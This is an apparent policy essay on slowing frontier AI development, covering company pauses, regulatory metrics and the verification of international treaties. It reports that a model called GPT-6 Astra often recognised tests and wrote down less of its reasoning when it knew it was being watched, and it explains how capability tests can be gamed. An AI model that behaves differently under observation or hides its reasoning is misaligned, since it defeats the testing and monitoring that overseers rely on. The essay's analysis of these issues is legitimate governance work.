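OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company said it would stop all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, such as a web browser. Judging by the wording, the pause seems aimed at work in which the models could act on other systems, though the press described it as a pause in training. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It gave no date, so this too was a moratorium the company could end when it chose.

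OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. Either OpenAI had resumed some of the work by then, or it had already done most of the training before it stopped. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 had not been released, but they had no comparable way to check what the company was running internally.

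### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pre-training its next frontier model in January instead of November. By the company's account, the delay did not follow an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

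Amodei had complained in September that the pause proposed in 2023 came without a plan for using the time. Anthropic did have a plan for this delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters to make stealing a model's weights harder, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. None of these projects addressed how using Claude affects people's skills.

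Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse. It had continued to release new models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although the article makes the postponement sound like a halt to all new releases.

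In addition, Anthropic began what Amodei called an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security could start at once. This is a form of pacing, since it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. (Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.)

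A hostile blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, questions how outsiders could know that the delay had happened, since they did not see the original November date and will not see training start. But it also cites a document for investors, filed on 26 October before Anthropic's shares went on sale, in which the company said it had recently delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the blogger accepts that the schedule changed in some way. The filing also shows that the decision was at least five weeks old when the essay announced it.

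The 14-day rule is harder to check because someone would have to know which jobs inside the company used the new model and whether each one counted as safety work. A project to make a model follow instructions better might count as both safety and capability research.

Outside evaluators could do this if they had enough access. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company. But Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full employee access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

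### Whether the frontier slowed

A delay at one company slows the frontier only if that company is in the lead, and then by no more than the length of its lead. If the leader is four weeks ahead and stops for six, a rival that keeps its pace catches up after four. Anthropic led the ranking in November, but so narrowly that much of its delay could have no effect on the frontier.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's pre-training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even within the company, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimated delay is short partly because research and development did not stop.

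He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if the company keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures come from a model of a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland calls similar estimates highly uncertain. But a medical school could not revise a course in four weeks, so even if the actual delay were several times longer, it would leave little time to protect people's skills.

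Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. He doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to control a superintelligence.

The evaluation organisation METR, which had access to internal data and staff at Anthropic from August to October, found that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At twice the speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still achieve in a year what had previously taken about 92 weeks. At 1.3 times, it would achieve about 60 weeks' worth. In both cases, it would make less progress than planned but still more than it had made in a year at its earlier speed.

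After the September essay, Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators as Anthropic had. Elon Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would only delay their release. None of these statements included a limit on speed that others could see a company break.

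Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, while Google and OpenAI released their own flagships. Customers therefore had new models to adopt throughout the autumn. This does not prove that the heads of the companies were insincere, because a model released ten days after a promise was largely finished before it, and a slowdown in training would take months to show.

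Anthropic's delay of Mythos earlier in the year is a clearer case of a company holding back a release. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If his account is right, the delay was a commercial sacrifice. It gave the public four more months without the model, but it did not require anyone to stop developing the next one.

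### Leading by example

Amodei answers the charge that one company cannot slow a race by arguing that it can change how the others compete. He calls this a "race to the top", meaning that a company shows a responsible practice is possible and then lets competition spread it. He insists that the phrase doesn't mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

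Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic describes its 2023 safety policy as the first of its kind. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. Twelve of the 20 had published one by the time METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) came out. Governments were involved in the summit, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is a clearer case of copying, because Altman made it in direct response to Amodei.

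But publishing a policy or admitting an evaluator barely slows a company down, and the evidence is weaker for practices that slow it more. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished its first Claude chatbot and withheld it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* notes that a race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had made the right choice but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The decision probably cost his company billions of dollars.

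Anthropic then had about 50 employees, and a leading company might have more influence. Amodei says the race to the top works better for a company that is ahead, though it also works to some extent for one that is behind. But he admits that being ahead accelerates the field.

Mowshowitz thinks this admission undermines the strategy. On his account, Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and its rivals are drawn into both. He allows that this might be worthwhile if the safety practices at the top were good enough, but he considers them woefully inadequate. Since Amodei grants that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason to accept the downsides of being first.

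The events of 2022 weaken both men's arguments to some extent, because restraint by a small company did not prevent a race, and the race began without Anthropic's product. By 2026 Mowshowitz has the stronger case, because Anthropic has one of the leading models and its rivals have reason to match every release. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, so the size of its effect on them is unknown.

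Whether other companies follow one that slows down depends on the game they are in. In a trust game, a visible delay by the leader may persuade a rival that it is safe to slow down too, but in a prisoner's dilemma the rival uses the delay to catch up. OpenAI's statement of 30 November came hours after Amodei's, but Tech Trenches found no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body in it. The statement was a proposal for the whole industry, so it did not show what OpenAI would do if Anthropic slowed down alone.

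Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, according to WPXI. The rise does not establish that caution is good for business, which would give rivals a reason to copy it. An index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them, and investors may also have thought six weeks too short to matter.

The race to the top is also weak at protecting human capacities because it depends on recruits, customers or journalists rewarding the better practice. A bank that buys an AI system has good reason to prefer one that hackers cannot steal. But users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave higher ratings than usual to conversations that could weaken their judgement, so rivals might see no reason to copy a chatbot that left more of the thinking to its users.

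## How national law could limit the pace of development

A law can bind a company and its rivals at the same time, which a company's own promise or example cannot do. Suppose two American companies each need two extra months to test a new model properly. If only one waits, it spends those months selling an old model against its rival's new one and may lose customers permanently. If the law requires both to wait, both start earning money from their new models later, but neither falls behind the other.

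The companies admit they feel this pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It says its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

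Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei thinks governments may have to grant limited exemptions so that companies can cooperate on safety. A statute that requires all the companies to slow down avoids this problem.

The law still has to make breaches unprofitable. If releasing a model a month early is worth $500 million to a company, and the regulator catches one breach in four, the fine has to exceed $2 billion. If the regulator cannot detect breaches, no fine is large enough, so the choice of what to measure matters a great deal.

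### Training compute

Training compute is the easiest quantity to calculate. For most large language models, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, and training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25. The developer has the exact records, and the owner of the data centre knows how many chips ran and for how long, so a regulator can compare the two.

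So far, compute has mostly been used to decide which companies have to follow a rule. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a proposal for federal legislation that Anthropic published in June 2026. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Unlike a cap on compute, it would give those companies more duties without limiting how large a model they could train.

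A company could obey a compute cap and still improve its models through post-training, distillation, longer computing time for each answer or more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years an unchanged cap would allow a model that would have needed eight times as much compute at the start. The regulator could lower the cap each year, but it would have to know about methods that companies keep secret. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to fall, and wants to eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds.

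### Tested capability

A regulator could instead test a model on tasks such as breaking into a protected computer network, and forbid further development above a certain score until the developer has adequate safeguards. This measures the danger more directly. But the developer has the model before anyone else and knows best how to get good work out of it, while outside testers depend on the access the developer gives them.

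A company can stay under a capability limit by testing its model in conditions that lower its score. Suppose the limit is 50 tasks out of 100, and a model completes 40 by itself but 65 with a web browser and more time. The company can pass by submitting the model without the browser or the extra time, then add both afterwards. The model may also behave differently during a test. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

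Even an honestly run test need not slow development, because a company that already has the required safeguards can continue past the threshold without pausing. Supporters of this approach regard that as an advantage. The tests that developers and legislators have in mind also concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, so a chatbot that writes all of a pupil's essays would pass them.

### The share of research done by AI

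Amodei worries most about AI systems that build their successors, so a law might limit how much AI research such systems do. Mowshowitz writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to receive reports on how far companies have automated this research. Developers now hold nearly all the data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code by hand to using agents that write and edit whole files. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems.

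The share of the code that AI writes is different from its share of the research, and neither measures how fast the research goes. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks, eight of them programming and two deciding what to try. If AI does the programming in a tenth of the time, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast. AI has written all the code, but people's decisions still take up 71% of the time, so a law that reserved half the working time for people would permit this speedup.

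If the law measured automation by how much code AI wrote, a company could have employees lightly edit the AI's code and record it as their own. Reports on automation would help a regulator anticipate problems, but they would be a poor way to limit the pace of development.

### Time between training and use

A mandatory waiting period between training and release is harder to enforce than it looks, because the public sees when a company releases a model, but only the company knows when it finished training. The rule's effect also depends on when the wait begins. If it begins at the end of pre-training, a company can fill it with post-training that it would have done anyway.

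A release delay does not affect a company's internal research, so Amodei proposes that companies wait before using a new model for that research. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while his own company has adopted one of 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A regulator could extend the wait, and the law would make narrow exceptions for safety work.

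The effect of a mandatory wait depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which researchers may use in the meantime. Suppose developing the next model takes 120 days of research with the newest AI, and research goes half as fast with the previous AI. During a 90-day wait, the company does 45 days' worth of work and has 75 left, so the job takes 165 days instead of 120. If better AI cuts the same job to 30 days, and research with the previous AI goes a fifth as fast, the company does 18 days' worth of work during the wait and has 12 left. The job then takes 102 days, more than three times as long as without the rule.

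The rule therefore slows development most when self-improvement is fastest, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. It would be much less effective if the company could claim that a new model did not advance the frontier, or that its research was for safety.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) suggests that even on an optimistic view, six more generations of Claude might be enough once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months, though the real delay would be shorter because work with older models continues. Häggström compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the companies to stop altogether.

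### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's outline of a federal law, published on 30 November 2026, is based on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) gives details on the first two, and UA.News on the rest.

1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and not only before they release it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly but could show the most sensitive material to evaluators or regulators alone.
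2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. They would also test how well a company protects its secrets. The government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, through a defined procedure.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
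4. The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Amodei calls this "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", and the waiting period is his main tool against it.
5. The law would pace the frontier in one of two ways. It could limit the compute that companies devote to increasing capabilities, or it could forbid them to train or deploy models above a given capability without suitable safeguards. Amodei prefers the second and would have an agency set the thresholds.

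Only the last two are meant to limit speed. The first three mostly let the government see what is happening, although the power to block training could stop a company completely. Anthropic had already proposed much of this in June, including a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious incidents within 15 days and an agency that could withdraw dangerous models, as the American aviation regulator can ground aircraft.

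Mowshowitz supports the risk reports but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law, SB 53, while keeping a separate policy. A company could similarly give the regulator one document and work from another. He has a similar worry about tests, because the leading laboratories already run them and a test matters only if failing it has consequences.

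Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he says companies that comply should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness. Critics quoted by Common Dreams say the plan would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Its prospects in Washington are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic* (2026) in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, but President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down and could veto a bill.

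### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They write that competition gives customers a choice and prevents one company from gaining too much power, and that countries want the strongest systems for their security. But they add that people must also keep their freedom and their control over the future.

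They propose two standards for the industry. One sets capability thresholds similar to Amodei's. The other limits how far a superintelligence may surpass people, which goes further than anything in his outline because it would apply even to a perfectly safe model. The reasoning, according to NDTV Profit, is that a system could do exactly what its makers intended and still end up beyond people's control.

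This differs considerably from 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and would require something like a global surveillance regime. Altman now calls the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. The statement does not specify the government's role. According to Mowshowitz, Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who also thinks progress needs a cap, does not know a good way to set one.

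Altman adds that the limits could rise "as human capabilities grow". If so, they should also fall when human capabilities shrink. If engineers stopped reading code, they would be less able to check what a model was doing, and a model that had been just within the limit would exceed it. Of the two proposals, only OpenAI's gives a regulator a reason to care whether people keep their skills, though the company does not draw this conclusion.

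The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can see what a model is doing and why. Developers currently rely a good deal on the model's written reasoning for this. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it somebody was reading, so a strict version of this test might already delay some models.

### Perplexity as a measure

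OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 at three successive positions. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5.

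Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but a legislator setting a limit would have little idea which abilities lay on either side of it.

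Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict. Laboratories calculate perplexity differently, and he has other reservations about the measure. Letting a model reason step by step can greatly improve its answers without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI also admits that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and Pachocki hesitated to publish the figures because competitors could see from them where the company stands.

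Those differences can be large. Suppose two models give a long word a probability of 1/8. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 8. The other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2, even though both models predict the word equally well. A regulator could correct for this by measuring perplexity per letter instead of per token. It would also have to test every model on the same secret text, since a model that had seen the text in training would score too well.

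Such a correction would not help with improvements made after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If a law had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful, and a METR employee he quotes prefers it to compute because it captures gains in efficiency. But a limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards post-training.

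### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to limiting the pace of development. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate such a model itself and, if necessary, make the developer restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine is $1.8 billion, slightly less than the fine needed in the example above.

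However, the Act does not limit how fast models may improve. A developer that runs the tests and deals with the risks can train a model ten times larger the following month. A developer that does not want to comply can keep the model out of Europe and go on using it in California.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state legislature first passed a version that would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version left this out. The Decoder groups the New York law with Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 as transparency measures that Anthropic supported. A company can comply with a transparency rule without slowing development. The reports may still have some effect, since Mowshowitz finds that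 they often contain information that is alarming and embarrassing for the laboratories.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police", and no court can enforce the accord. Amodei says the accord also advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Altman notes that the companies agreed under it to establish safety standards, and he would like them to discuss perplexity as part of that work. The accord might lead to a common limit one day, but the terms the companies have accepted cover oversight, not the speed of development.

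### Whether leading companies would write the rules for themselves

Critics suspect that companies such as Anthropic ask for regulation because it would hurt their competitors more. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules to their own advantage. David Sacks accused Anthropic of it in 2025. Freedom Bunker reports that after the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, told readers that rules for laboratories with large legal teams let established companies write the rules and shut everyone else out.

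The complaint has a sound economic basis. If compliance costs every company $20 million a year, it takes 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million but only 0.03% at one that earns $60 billion. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) argue that without start-ups, rich incumbents will control the market. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so they too have an interest in the matter.

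Anthropic's June proposal exempts companies below its thresholds, which answers the objection for almost all start-ups. It does not help the rare newcomers that could threaten the leaders, which are those that raise a few billion dollars to train a frontier model. Their research spending alone would bring them under the rules before they had any customers.

The choice of measure also affects which companies benefit. If every company had the same cap on compute, those behind could catch up while the leaders waited. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would also hold back whoever is ahead. But a capability threshold that companies may cross once they have expensive safeguards favours those that have already paid for them. Amodei prefers this version. He may well prefer it because it is the best protection against dangerous models, but a legislator worried about regulatory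 capture should examine it first, and an agency rather than the companies should decide which safeguards are enough.

Hot Air, a conservative website, makes a different accusation, that the outside auditors would come from a safety movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It exaggerates by treating nearly the whole field as if Anthropic controlled it. But auditors who depend on a company's goodwill or money are a problem in any industry. Congress could reduce the problem by having government employees do the most important tests and barring auditors with a financial interest in the result. This would not satisfy Le Pogam, who thinks Amodei has no plan for keeping the officials honest.

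According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and much of the public distrusts the industry. Events in October 2026 give both sides some support. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, so some of the lobbying was happening behind closed doors. After the leak, one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

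That last issue matters more for human capacities than the rest of the dispute. Mowshowitz wants states to stay free to regulate frontier models, but is open to federal law overriding them on ordinary questions such as child safety. State limits on how children may use chatbots could protect skills and relationships now. If Congress cancelled those limits in exchange for slowing frontier development, it would delay models that people may use in a few years but remove protection against the ones they already have.

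## How an international agreement could work and be checked

An American law can slow every developer in the United States but none in China. To slow both, the two governments would have to agree on a limit, and each would want to know that the other was keeping to it. If they are in a trust game, the lack of that knowledge may be the main obstacle to an agreement.

The survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that international cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and strong security around model weights preserve the American lead. But controls that hold back a rival do not slow American developers.

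### What an agreement would have to settle

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects superintelligence to be disastrous if anyone builds it soon, published a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They wrote it for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Any treaty that limits AI development would have to settle the same questions as this draft.

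The draft treaty restricts the training of large models and forbids research that would bring superintelligence closer or make compliance harder to check. People could keep using existing models, so pupils could still have chatbots do their homework.

The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. The limit for post-training would be lower, at 10^23, because it can improve a model a great deal with little compute. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead under monitoring.

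**Declarations.** Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip released in 2022) and keep the chips where inspectors can monitor them. The low threshold would limit what an unregistered cluster could do. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would do about 2 × 10^23 in a year and need five years to reach the main limit, while a cluster of 1,000 would need about a month.

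**Inspection.** Inspectors would track the chips and check what they are computing. This is the hardest part technically.

**The response to violations.** The draft starts with measures such as trade restrictions and, in extreme cases, allows sabotage or even force against a secret project. Other researchers have left this question open. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons from earlier security agreements, both list proportionate responses as a subject for future work.

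The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risks, and someone would have to judge when that was. Requiring every member to agree to end the halt would let one government prolong it indefinitely, but if members could leave at will, it would last only as long as the least patient government wanted.

MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and that better training methods could make it less effective.

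### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), bases its scheme on chips. The other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, have no physical form that an inspector could count.

Counting chips works much like an audit. Chip makers report how many chips they produced and who bought them, owners report where the chips are, and inspectors compare the two lists. Inspectors can then check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a country declares 2 million chips, and 1% of them are not at their listed locations. Inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

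Even 1% is a lot, because 20,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or 60 times the limit in MIRI's draft. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with plutonium, because a few kilograms unaccounted for at a large plant could be enough for a bomb. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, might also work for AI.

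Inspectors can't find unlisted chips by sampling a list, so they need the factories' records to find them. American sales records don't include the chips that China makes for itself, so a treaty would have to give inspectors access to Chinese chip factories, and presumably to Nvidia's suppliers.

States can look for undeclared data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, and satellite images can show its power lines and cooling equipment. A hidden site with 20,000 of these chips would need only about 28 megawatts and could pass for a large factory. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will learn to spread one training run across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They therefore do not rely on satellites and spies to find every site. These methods mainly make it riskier for a government to leave a site off its declaration.

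Timing a chip's reply to a coded message can also help prove where the chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the sender. The method fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret code and uses it to reply from another machine.

### Checking a training run without seeing it

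An inspector can know where the chips are without knowing what they are being used for. The same machine can switch from answering pupils' questions to training a forbidden model within a day. The developer won't readily open its files, because they contain trade secrets and perhaps military ones.

Harack and colleagues' answer depends on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but changing even one letter of the file would produce a different string. A check would go roughly as follows:

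1. While the developer trains a model, equipment in its data centre calculates commitments for the code, the data and the model's weights. The inspecting state receives only these strings.
2. Later, the developer takes the actual files to a neutral data centre, which both states have built and guard together.
3. Computers there calculate the strings again. If they match, the developer has brought the files it really used.
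4. The inspecting state's tests run on the files inside the neutral data centre.
5. Only the results leave the building, such as whether the run stayed below the limit.

The inspecting state has secrets to protect too. For example, a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). A developer that saw the tests in advance could also train its model to pass them.

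Inspectors could check a training run by repeating part of it. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals, so that inspectors can rerun the steps between two copies and see whether they get the same result. If a developer falsified 5% of the intervals to hide what it was doing, inspectors who repeated 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified interval. In a run with thousands of intervals, repeating 60 would take a small fraction of the original computation.

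The equipment in the first step can be the AI chips themselves or a separate device on the data centre's network that calculates commitments for all the traffic. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell series, already have "confidential computing", which lets them process data while keeping it secret and prove which program they ran. A state may prefer the separate device because it can be much simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can build it together or take samples apart.

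Harack reports that the OpenMined foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried out part of the process by inspecting a program together and running it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. He thinks this approach is probably good enough for commercial models but would not trust it with state secrets. Companies designed confidential computing to protect customers, and it may not survive a determined attack by the United States or China.

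The timing of inspections is also a problem. A government might accept them only if they come months after the work, when the secrets are less valuable. But a delay gives a cheater time to build a lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### What works now and what could escape

Harack and colleagues rate several kinds of agreement by how well states could check them.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
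|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

According to the paper's summary, states could verifiably carry out many AI agreements today, but this is mainly true of the first two rows. A slowdown needs the fourth, which is not possible today. The five years also start only once governments make a serious effort.

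Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install separate network devices in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take years, because chip makers would have to design them, prove the features had no hidden purpose and then wait for the new chips to replace old ones. Nobody yet knows what it would cost to install the network devices everywhere, or how well they would resist tampering.

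*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch it about 88% of the time. But the technical layers still need much research before states could rely on them, and a skilled intelligence service might defeat several layers at once.

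Even a well-run system could miss several things. The most powerful gaming graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Excluding them would make a treaty much easier to run but would leave a good deal of AI work unsupervised. Someone who stole a model's weights could use them on a small number of machines. Researchers can also invent a more efficient training method with a whiteboard and a few chips. MIRI's draft would forbid such research, but inspectors would find it far harder to spot than a data centre, and banning it would intrude much more on scientists' freedom.

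Weapons are the clearest gap in what inspectors could check. To find out whether a drone chooses its own targets, they would have to examine its software, and armies don't want their enemies to see it.

### One plan that failed and one treaty that worked

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put nuclear technology under international control. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working, and no great power would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

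The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the United States destroying its bombs before controls began. It also refused to give up its veto and saw foreign inspectors as spies. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A treaty that froze every developer at its present level would give China a similar complaint. American companies would keep their lead of several months for as long as the treaty lasted, and foreign inspectors would enter Chinese data centres to check compliance. Negotiators could avoid this by setting one ceiling slightly above the best existing model, so that developers who are behind could catch up before everyone stops. American officials would probably object to that as strongly as Stalin's officials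 objected to Baruch's plan.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, did much better. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged lists of missiles and bases, and inspectors visited to check the lists and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each country also kept inspectors outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States, which suggests that rivals can accept an unequal bargain if both expect to be safer.

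Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping to make the INF Treaty possible. But that treaty was easier to verify than a limit on AI would be, because it banned a whole class of missile and a single one proved a violation. A country under an AI treaty would still have millions of legal chips, and inspectors would have to find out what each group of them was computing.

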